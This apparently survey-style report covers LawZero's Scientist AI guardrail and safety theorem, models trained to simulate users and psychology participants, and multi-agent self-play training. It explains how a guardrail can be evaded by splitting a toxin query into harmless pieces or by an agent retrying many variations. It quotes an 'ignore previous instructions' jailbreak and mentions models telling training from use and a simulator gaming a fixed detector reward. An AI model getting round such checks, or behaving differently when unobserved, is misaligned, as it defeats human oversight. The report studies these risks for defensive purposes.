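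An honest predictor will answer dangerous questions accurately, so LawZero adds a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, ordinary software around the predictor, called the scaffold, uses the predictor to estimate how likely that answer is to cause harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives this a 55% chance. It then estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to an event the designers have listed as harmful. The scaffold withholds the 55% and returns only a symbol for "no prediction".

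The formal rule compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{answer}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{no answer})$$

Here $H$ is the harmful event and $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The scaffold withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold. LawZero doesn't give the risk of harm without an answer in the toxin case. If it were 2%, answering would raise the log-odds by about 3.0. If it were 29%, because the user could easily find the method elsewhere, answering would raise them by only about 0.05, and the scaffold might release the answer. The logarithmic scale also makes the rule sensitive to rare disasters, since an increase in risk from one in a million to ten in a million raises the log-odds by about 2.3.

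The rule is cautious only if withholding an answer is safe, which it isn't when someone asks about an antidote. It also applies to each answer separately, so a user could split the toxin question into twenty harmless-looking questions about chemistry. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold consider earlier questions, but they acknowledge that many acceptable answers could still add up to a serious risk. They leave for future work how to divide a total risk budget among individual answers.

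### The safety theorem

The posterior may be harmless, but training passes through many imperfect predictors on the way to it and never quite arrives. The theorem concerns those imperfect predictors. A predictor counts as dangerous if running it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering anything. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of dangerous predictors. Because training involves chance, such as the random starting parameters, it could produce many different predictors, and $\nu_t(\mathcal{A})$ is the probability that the one it has produced by step $t$ is dangerous. For every step,

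$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by grouping predictors into narrow bands with similar values of the loss $J$. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction in any band. If at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the theorem would place no useful limit on that chance.

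The proof takes a few lines. Within each band $B$, the dangerous fraction after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$, by the definitions of the two factors. Averaging over the bands gives

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) = \sum_B \nu_t(\mathcal{A}\mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B \nu_t(B) = C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$$

Nearly all the substance is therefore in the assumptions.

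| Assumption | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are very rare in every loss band before training | An argument from the number of errors that must line up |
| Training multiplies their share of a band by only a limited factor | Training never rewards consequences |
| Training can't reach predictors that were impossible at the start | A technical condition |
| Nobody chose the prior or the data to steer the outcome | Assumed |
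| The posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | To be checked for each kind of harm |

The result depends mainly on the first two assumptions. The last two matter because the posterior is both the training target and the standard for what counts as dangerous. If the data don't reveal a hazard, the guardrail will miss it, and the predictor won't count as dangerous under the theorem either.

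Bengio and colleagues use a thought experiment about a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to argue that few predictors would make all the errors needed to cause severe harm. To severely harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this calculation as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

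But the assumption of independence fits neural networks poorly, because one set of parameters produces every answer. A single tendency to underrate slow psychological harm could cause all 10,000 errors, and that tendency might not be rare. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring training to include many questions about harm. A general tendency to underrate harm would then raise the loss, and training would tend to reduce it. How well this works depends on how much weight those questions get and how closely they resemble the ones that matter in use.

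The rarity of dangerous predictors also doesn't by itself show that training will avoid them. Bengio compares a dangerous predictor to a winning strategy in Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, random play succeeds with probability $10^{-200}$. Yet reinforcement learning finds such strategies, because it rewards winning. Accurate predictors are extremely rare among random networks too, and LawZero expects training to find one. The argument therefore depends on whether the signals that guide training towards accuracy could also accidentally guide it towards a dangerous predictor.

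An appendix to the paper analyses that possibility with a more detailed bound for each band:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A} \mid B) \le \exp\big[K_B(t) + K_B^{\mu} + \log N_H(B) - d_B \Psi_B\big]$$

The term $d_B \Psi_B$ measures rarity. It grows with $d_B$, the effective number of ways in which predictors in the band can differ, which could be enormous because there are so many possible questions. The other terms offset this rarity. $K_B(t)$ measures how well the quantities that guide training, such as gradients, happen to pick out dangerous predictors. $K_B^{\mu}$ measures any bias towards danger in the starting parameters, and $N_H(B)$ counts the different patterns of error that could cause the harm. Bengio and colleagues expect $K_B(t)$ to depend on how many errors the harm requires, not on the far larger number of possible questions. They suggest testing whether gradients and similar quantities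 can predict which of several predictors with equal loss belong to a stand-in dangerous group.

Searching for dangerous predictors could disprove a claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Low-loss bands are especially hard to study because random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't draw many and count the dangerous ones. The paper also offers a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about training. If the predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor becomes safe in the limit. This result doesn't cover a predictor whose training stops before convergence, as all real training does.

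### Predictions that change the outcome

A predictor trained without regard to consequences may still have to make forecasts that influence events. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 30%, and a 90% chance if the forecast is higher, because depositors panic. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor answer a separate question for each possible forecast $q$, namely how likely the event would be if the system announced $q$. The scaffold then looks for a forecast that remains correct after its own release:

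$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \operatorname{do}(\tilde{Q}(y\mid x) = q)\big)$$

The "do" notation means that someone sets the published forecast to $q$, as in an experiment. When several forecasts qualify, as they do for the bank, the scaffold chooses by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm. Sometimes no forecast qualifies. For example, a road might jam 80% of the time when the forecast is below 50%, but only 20% of the time when it is higher, because drivers stay at home. Every forecast is then wrong, and the scaffold would publish one with the smallest possible error.

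This takes the choice away from the network, but the choice still isn't neutral. Publishing 5% helps to save the bank, and whoever wrote the rule decided that the forecast should do that. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest instead choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. They also say that getting accurate answers to these what-if questions is an open problem. Past data may not help much, because they contain no examples of how people react to this predictor.

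### Cost and capability

Bengio thinks that Scientist AI need not cost more than an ordinary model and might be more capable. When Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, replied that companies would then be investing more in it, Bengio said that they hadn't yet seen the mathematics and were too absorbed in competing with one another to try a different method. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, while a full-scale model would cost billions. Wiblin also asked whether the work would arrive too late to matter. Bengio answered that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even with no guarantee that any will work.

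LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The theory supports this in the narrow sense that a single target, the posterior, serves both. The approach does sacrifice some usefulness, because the guardrail will sometimes withhold answers that people need and developers can't learn directly from what worked for customers. Rewriting trillions of tokens and running the Explainer also take computing power, and LawZero hasn't published measurements of how much either requires.

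LawZero could build the system most cheaply by training an existing language model further on contextualised data, but the safety argument wouldn't apply to the resulting predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify a randomly initialised network instead, because a language model may already have picked up human drives and the rarity argument starts from random parameters. They still regard experiments with existing models as useful evidence about the approach.

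A predictor that never acts also can't run experiments to decide between two theories that fit the data equally well. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this and say the predictor would average over both theories. LawZero would let people or the scaffold gather new evidence, and the predictor would estimate what each experiment might show. Records of past experiments would also help the predictor learn about causes, but a company whose models learn directly from their own experiments might still progress faster.

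### Agents built on the predictor

Many customers want systems that carry out tasks, and a truth predictor can be part of one. Bengio told Wiblin that a scaffold could use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, then take the best one. The system would then have goals, but people would have written them down. Bengio also said that recent work extends the safety argument to agents trained on this basis. The published theorem covers only a single predictor, not agents or several predictors that interact.

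LawZero's nearer-term plan is to use the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would estimate the harm from each action an agent proposes and block those that are too risky. The safety argument is harder to sustain here than when the predictor answers a user's questions, because the theorem relies on the predictor's errors rarely lining up by chance, and an agent that keeps trying can find the errors that suit it. If a guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous action in a thousand, an agent that can submit a thousand independent variations has about a 63% chance of getting one through. Bengio acknowledges that the agents would also need to be designed not to exploit the guardrail, and says that plans for this exist.

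Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. Bengio thinks society should make this choice, ideally democratically. Bengio and colleagues note that a definition robust enough for a powerful AI to optimise would arguably solve the alignment problem. They hope a less robust one will be enough, because the definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and the predictor is never trained to pursue it.

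### Misuse

The theorem doesn't cover people who use an honest predictor for harmful ends. To limit this misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues propose letting the public ask only whether statements are factually true. Members of the public couldn't ask what a particular person would do, because they could get instructions for making a drug by asking how an expert chemist would make it. A second copy of the system would filter out other harmful questions.

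LawZero also expects common jailbreaks to be much less effective. A message telling the system to ignore its previous instructions would be input as a record that someone wrote those words, and the predictor isn't trained to follow instructions. An owner who removes the guardrail is a harder problem. Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize power may now be a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control, partly because Scientist AI offers a way to prevent the accident. To prevent such a seizure of power, Bengio proposes international agreement on who controls advanced AI.

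### Experiments so far

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments with Scientist AI. They propose several, such as asking a predictor whether a claim is true and whether someone would make it, in otherwise identical questions. They also suggest checking that answers stay the same across translations and paraphrases.

The published experiment on LawZero's *Research* page concerns ordinary language models. Fornasiere and other researchers disturbed the activations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models read a particular sentence, by setting some activations to zero or adding random noise. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often perfectly. Some developers zero activations during training, so a model might be able to tell training from use and behave differently. The experiment is relevant to the risks LawZero wants to avoid, but it doesn't test contextualised data,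 the rarity of dangerous predictors or the guardrail. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' models.

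## Experiments with models trained to predict people

User models are much easier to build and test than Scientist AI. Chatbot logs already record what people wrote, so researchers can train a model on some of the conversations and compare its output with the rest. They can do the same with the choices people make in psychology experiments. In both cases, the model should reproduce what a person would do, including any mistakes.

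### UserLM

Naous and colleagues trained their user models, called UserLM, on the WildChat logs. After removing near-duplicates, they had 384,336 English conversations with ChatGPT. They split the data by user, so no user's conversations appeared in both the training and test sets. A conversation with three user messages gives four training examples: the opening message, two follow-ups and the token that ends the conversation.

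GPT-4o wrote a summary of what each user wanted. The researchers kept the summary to a general statement of the goal, which leaves the wording and the order of the details to the model simulating the user. That model just copies out a very detailed summary, but without any summary, nobody can steer it towards a particular task.

To measure how well a model predicts real users' messages, they used perplexity:

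$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On PRISM, a separate collection of about 8,000 conversations, the eight-billion-parameter UserLM scored 7.4 when given the summaries. An assistant version of Llama of the same size, told to play a user, scored 36.3. The base model that UserLM started from scored 40.9, so a base model isn't a good user model without further training.

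However, a base model was a better starting point for a user model than a finished assistant. User models that the researchers trained from assistants had higher perplexity, and the larger assistant gave a worse result than the smaller one (27.3 versus 18.5).

One test measured whether a simulated user stays in role. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer, which a real user wouldn't know. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer. In another test, the assistant suggests doing something else, and the simulated user should stick to the original question.

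| Measure | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM (8 billion) | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Words copied from the summary of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score, out of 100) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Rated human by an AI-text detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
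| Sticking to the original question | 71% | 95% | – |

Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulated users, but their results support a weaker claim, that a better assistant isn't reliably a better simulated user. GPT-4o stayed in role much less often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which did so 80% of the time, but GPT-4o did better on three of the six measures.

### Why assistants play users badly

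Assistant training rewards complete, well-organised messages, whereas people typing to a chatbot save effort, leave things out and add them later. An assistant also learns to answer whenever someone asks for help, which is the wrong response in the multiple-choice test. Naous and colleagues connect the readiness to accept a change of subject with sycophancy, the tendency to please the other party. A model playing the user has to be more stubborn. It also has to end conversations, which an assistant gets little practice at because the user normally decides when to leave.

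Masking users' words probably adds to the problem, because assistant training can then change how the model writes them without penalizing errors. Telling the finished assistant to make typos or be brief changes only the prompt, and Danilov and colleagues found that much of the Assistant persists during role-play. No experiment has yet separated these causes, for instance by training assistants on short, untidy answers and checking whether they play users better.

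Training a model on real people can matter more than its size. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model with only half a billion parameters could imitate real customers well, while conversations from a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored very low for realism.

### The fall in GPT-4o's score

Naous and colleagues then used the simulated users to test GPT-4o as an assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks. GPT-4o had to learn what each task required through conversation. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did.

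UserLM was harder to converse with than GPT-4o. It repeated required information in 54% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, and some of its conversations took two turns while others took seven. It also added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a particular name for a function, 44% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o.

Not all of the 17-point fall comes from realistic behaviour. UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the information in each task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and an assistant can't solve a problem if it is missing part of the description. UserLM also invented demands, which may have led the assistant away from the solution that the tests checked for. Some real users are just as incomplete and inconsistent, but Naous and colleagues didn't have people attempt the same 65 tasks. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o's score as the assistant depended heavily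 on which model simulated the user, but not which score is closer to the one it would get with real users.

### Frustrating a simulated shopper

A user model trained on logs might have learned only how people respond to the assistant in those logs. To test this, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (*ConvApparel*, 2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. Without warning participants, they assigned one in five shopping tasks to a deliberately bad recommender, which misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched the catalogue poorly. Participants reported well over twice as much frustration with it as with the other recommender.

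The researchers built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions. The second was also given three similar human conversations before each message, and the third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. In the main test, the second and third used only conversations with the good recommender and were then tested with the bad one. Both adapted much as people had: they expressed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a summary also titled *ConvApparel*, describe the instructions-only shopper as unnaturally polite and patient.

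A language model judged how frustrated the simulated shoppers were. Its ratings of real conversations agreed fairly well with those of human observers but only weakly with the shoppers' own reports. Human observers were no better at guessing what shoppers felt. The test therefore shows that the simulated shoppers looked frustrated in the way real ones do, which is enough for testing how a recommender treats customers but not for estimating how customers feel.

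All three were still easy to detect. A classifier trained on real and simulated conversations was 99% accurate, and even a program that only counted words and pairs of words reached 92%. But fine-tuning removed the most obvious signs. A classifier trained to spot the shopper that was given only instructions, without fine-tuning, caught just 4% of the fine-tuned shopper's conversations.

### Rewarding user models

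Later projects added reinforcement learning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed *UserLM-R1* to simulate customers who could bargain with sales agents and resist manipulation. It comes from a different team than UserLM and was trained on generated Chinese conversations instead of real logs. Before each reply, the model writes out its reasoning, including what the agent is trying to do and how the customer's trust, patience and mood have changed. Training rewarded it for staying in character, reasoning soundly and recognising traps such as false urgency.

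A GPT-4o judge gave the larger version 77 out of 100 for single replies to manipulative agents, compared with 60 for the best competing model. Over whole conversations, the larger version did no better than DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model that human evaluators slightly preferred, by 48 conversations to 44 with 28 ties. The scoring also rewards user models for being shrewder than many real customers. People give in to false urgency, so a user model that never does will make a pushy sales agent look less effective than it is.

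Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, rewarded realism more directly. Their UserLM-2.0 first learns to imitate real users and then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \cdot (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

Quality is 1 if the model avoids basic faults, such as slipping into the assistant's role, and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task the model conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a detector classifies the messages as a real user's. Termination adds 0.2 if the model ends the conversation at the right time and subtracts 0.2 if it ends too early. A conversation that conveys the whole task and ends at the right time scores 2.2 if the detector classifies the messages as a real user's and 1.2 if it doesn't.

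The detector has to be updated during training. A model trained against a fixed detector earned the full naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns, which made it less like a real user. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the model's latest conversations.

A conversation counts as valid if it has no basic faults, ends properly, conveys at least 80% of the task and fools at least one of three detectors. One detector is trained specifically on the simulator being tested, so it is the hardest to fool.

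| Simulated user | Share of task conveyed | Fooled at least one detector | Average score from the hardest detector | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 80% | 10% | 0.3% | 7% |
| UserLM (8 billion) | 64% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76% | 68% | 25% | 28% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88% | 72% | 9% | 46% |
| Real users | 96% | 100% | 96% | 80% |

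Reinforcement learning made the model much better at conveying its task, but afterwards the hardest detector could recognise it more easily, probably because the model had developed patterns that a detector could learn. On tasks with seven parts, only 13% of its conversations were valid. Unlike the original UserLM, UserLM-2.0 started from an assistant model, and it outperformed the original even before reinforcement learning. The data and the base model's version also differed, so this doesn't overturn the earlier comparison of starting points, but starting from a base model is evidently not essential.

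Simulated users fool people more easily than they fool detectors. *PersonaForge* (2026) asked annotators to pick out real users among 64 transcripts, and they were right 51.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Only 16 of the transcripts came from real users, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

### Training assistants with simulated users

An unrealistic simulated user can still be useful if it leads developers to the right conclusions about their assistants. Gul and colleagues give the example of SimulatorArena, a 2025 benchmark by Dou and others that tests this by comparing how an assistant performs with simulated users and with real ones.

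In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested which simulated user trains the better assistant. They gave copies of a small, three-billion-parameter assistant the same reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One copy trained with an ordinary assistant model told to play a user, and another with a version of that model fine-tuned on WildChat users. 283 people then worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the reply they preferred at each turn.

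The copy trained with the fine-tuned user beat the original assistant 58.1% of the time. The copy trained with the role-player won 50.6%, which is no measurable improvement. Both copies had earned high rewards in training, but when Suh and colleagues paired the role-player's copy with the fine-tuned user, its score fell from 88.5 to 72.9. The other copy scored 82.5 with the fine-tuned user and 88.7 with the role-player. The role-player's tidy, cooperative messages seem to have prepared the assistant for only a narrow range of conversations.

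Larger fine-tuned user simulators produced assistants that scored higher on a benchmark built from real conversations, but using a larger role-playing model as the user gave no significant gain. The fine-tuned simulator did not significantly improve results in mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the person.

This is the best evidence that predicting people has a practical benefit, because real people made the final judgement. This fine-tuned user improved an assistant even though only 14% of its conversations were valid in Gul and colleagues' tests. However, the assistants were very small, and nobody has published a similar comparison for a leading commercial model.

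### Centaur and human choices

Chat logs rarely show why people type what they do. Psychology experiments give researchers more control, because every participant faces a known set of options. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 160 such experiments into a dataset called Psych-101, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, choices and results. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on this text, computing the loss only on the participants' responses, and called the resulting model Centaur.

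The main test used the tenth of participants whom the researchers had held back from training. Centaur's average loss per response was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

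The harder tests used experiments that differed from those in Centaur's training data, Psych-101. That dataset includes a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and Centaur also predicted people's choices in a version about magic carpets. It did well when the researchers added a third option to a two-option gambling task. It also predicted people's responses to logical reasoning problems better than Llama did, although the researchers had deliberately left that subject out of the training data.

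Critics doubt that these results make Centaur a model of the mind. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person over a whole session. Suppose someone makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches once, after the other machine becomes the better one. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, but a simulated player following that rule would never switch.

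Namazova and colleagues found signs of this weakness in Centaur. In a slot-machine task of this kind, some simulated participants kept choosing the first machine long after it had stopped paying well. In a card-sorting task outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do. The slot-machine result is weaker evidence because its comparison data came from a simple learning model rather than from people.

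The two groups also disagree about the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left to make. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play it alone and found that it earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues measured how often it picked the better option as the game went on and didn't find the human pattern, so Centaur may be reaching similar overall scores in a different way.

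Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. On four tasks, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the specialised models on all four tasks. Given only the sequence of past choices, Centaur still beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns in the data.

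The false instruction is a less decisive test than it looks, because the text still showed a participant who had been choosing other letters, and anyone predicting that participant's next choice should expect the pattern to continue. The results with no instructions are harder to dismiss, since they show how much of Centaur's success can come from patterns in the choices alone. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks don't refute the wider programme but do "shift the burden of proof".

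Some of the dispute is about what counts as a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur offers no mechanism for how people think, and so can only model behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly objects to inferring a humanlike mind from humanlike output. Better predictions wouldn't answer either objection. On present evidence, Centaur predicts choices well in familiar kinds of experiment, but its makers have not shown that it reaches those predictions as a person would.

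Centaur may still help psychologists find explanations. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, who include makers of Centaur and one of its critics, had language models invent theories of how people choose between two products and design experiments to tell the theories apart. Centaur stood in for the participants. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The theories' errors were 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two classic theories. The method only needs Centaur to be right where the theories disagree. The team ran the search once, on a task close to Centaur's training data, and expects it to work less well on tasks that are less similar to that data.

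### Whose behaviour, and whose words

A user model reproduces the behaviour of the people in its data, who are not typical. The WildChat logs behind Suh and colleagues' user model come from people who talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Users have since had years to learn what chatbots can do, and they now give them longer jobs involving files and other software, which WildChat doesn't contain. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 leans heavily towards people from rich Western countries, and it lacks the information on age or personality that a model would need to predict individual differences. Naous and colleagues suggest adapting general user models to particular groups, such as non-native English speakers, but this would require some data from each group.

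A model that learns to copy people's wording may also miss the beliefs and feelings behind it. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a model to describe a user's state of mind before writing that user's reply, and to make the description fit what the real person wrote. In a study with 111 participants, its responses were closest to the participants' own of the models compared. Gul and colleagues found almost none of the model's conversations valid, but they could test only a version built to predict opinions.

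Training on logs creates a privacy risk, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and a model can repeat parts of its training text. Gul and colleagues recommend privacy-protecting training methods or synthetic data. However, *Evaluating Customer Simulators* used customer data with personal details disguised, and warns that this may have made the conversations seem less realistic.

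As these models improve, they become more useful for impersonation. UserLM-2.0 learns by fooling detectors, which could also help someone fill a forum with fake customers. Naous and colleagues warn that UserLM may produce toxic text more readily than an assistant, because it started from a base model without the usual safety training. The detector that was hardest to fool in Gul and colleagues' tests offers some defence. Website operators who had samples of a particular model's output could probably train a detector to recognise most of it, but they would first need to know which model to look for.

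### Substitutes for users

A user model is a poor substitute for an assistant because it is meant to write what a user would write. If asked why a loaf came out flat, it should respond as another baker with the same problem might, and in one of UserLM's tests, trying to answer a question like this counts as a failure. Some people, such as psychologists planning experiments or customers of the commercial user model Persimmon, do want a simulated person. Naous and colleagues also suggest using such models to estimate survey responses and to judge assistants' answers from a user's point of view.

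Most of the experiments, however, use the model to test or train an assistant. The user model replaces some of the people who would otherwise try out each new version. Naous and colleagues would use simulated users to find common faults quickly, but still bring in real experts for fields such as law, science and creative writing.

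## Experiments that train several agents together

Training an assistant with a simulated user is a small case of multi-agent training, because two models converse and one of them learns from the result. Other researchers train language models in games, teams and contests with other models or with copies of themselves. They usually want the model to reason or cooperate better, and most reward it for winning a game or completing a shared task, so nobody has to rate its answers.

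### An episode with several agents

When several agents share an episode, each has its own view of the situation, its own actions and its own reward. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, use a standard formal description of this. The world is in some state $s$ that no agent sees in full. Agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$ using its own history $h_i$, which contains what it has seen and done so far. The agents' actions together determine the next state $s'$:

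$$a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i), \qquad s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the model that controls agent $i$. Each agent then sees part of the new state and receives a reward $R_i$ at the end of the episode.

In one task, four agents each hold a private number from 1 to 99, and the team has to list all four in ascending order. The state includes the numbers, the unread messages and how many tokens each agent has left. An agent sees its own number and any messages it opens, and its actions are the text it writes, including messages to teammates. If any agent submits the correct list, all four receive the reward.

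That task is cooperative because everyone receives the same reward. In a zero-sum game such as tic-tac-toe, one player's gain is the other's loss. In mixed-motive games, which researchers use to study whether trained agents cooperate, the players' interests partly align and partly conflict.

Researchers also choose which agents learn. In self-play, one model takes every role, so its opponent improves as fast as it does, but both sides have the same weaknesses. Training several different models at once avoids some of these shared weaknesses but takes more computing power. A third option is to train only a coordinator, which divides up a job and assigns the parts to helpers whose parameters stay fixed. This makes learning simpler, because only one agent's behaviour changes, but the helpers never learn to work together better.

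### Working out who earned the reward

After an episode, most training methods subtract an average from the reward and make actions that did better than average more likely. In self-play, the choice of average matters. Suppose a model plays four games against itself, and the rules favour whoever moves first.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player's score | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
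| Second player's score | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| First player's credit, one shared average (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second player's credit, one shared average (0) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| First player's credit, own average (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Second player's credit, own average (−0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

With one shared average, training rewards the model for the advantage of moving first, so it reinforces most of what the model does as first player and discourages most of what it does as second player. Separate averages correct for that advantage, so the largest positive credit goes to the second player's only win, which was harder to achieve.

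In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) keep a running average of rewards for each role in each game. Without these separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that separate averages made less difference in a cooperative card game. This makes sense because the two players in that game usually earn similar rewards, so their averages would be similar too.

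A long game also requires deciding which turn deserves the credit. Yuan and colleagues give each turn the rewards that come from that point on, minus the average:

$$A_k = \sum_{j \ge k} r_j - \text{average}$$

If a cooperative game awards 1, 0 and 1 points over three turns, the first turn gets 2 and the other two get 1 each before the average is subtracted, so no turn gets credit for points the players had already earned. When the researchers gave every turn the same total instead, the score of a model trained on tic-tac-toe fell from 50 to 35 on a small version of the card game Hanabi, but the same model got better at a simplified form of poker. Models trained without separate averages also did worse on some games and better on others.

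Jha and colleagues don't divide credit within a team at all. Eight teams attempt the same problem independently, and each team's reward is

$$R = S\,(1 - 0.25\,u)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the fraction of its token allowance that it used. If four teams succeed using half their allowance, they earn 0.875 each and the average over all eight is about 0.44. Every token written by a successful team then gets the same positive credit, including the tokens of a member who contributed nothing. Habits that successful and failed teams have in common cancel out over many comparisons. The method needs no judge of individual contributions, but an idle agent on a good team can go uncorrected for some time.

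### Self-play on two-player games

SPIRAL trains one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. Liu and colleagues ran 400 training steps with 128 samples in each. They tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involved games. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

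| Starting model | Type | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Post-trained | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Post-trained | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

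Liu and colleagues think the games teach habits of reasoning that also help in mathematics. For example, a poker player with the worst card may analyze the choice case by case, losing one chip by folding or two by calling, and a similar habit helps with an equation that has a different solution for each value of $n$. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics answers. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the answers. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the games but 28% of the answers, perhaps because fewer mathematics problems call for them.

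These counts show that the habits and the scores rose together, but not that one caused the other. The post-trained models gained at most two points, so much of the base models' improvement may come from something ordinary post-training also provides, such as writing out the reasoning before answering. The game results also suggest this. On six games, three of them new, the base model averaged 18.7% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model 59.5%, and an instruction-tuned model with no game training 57.6%.

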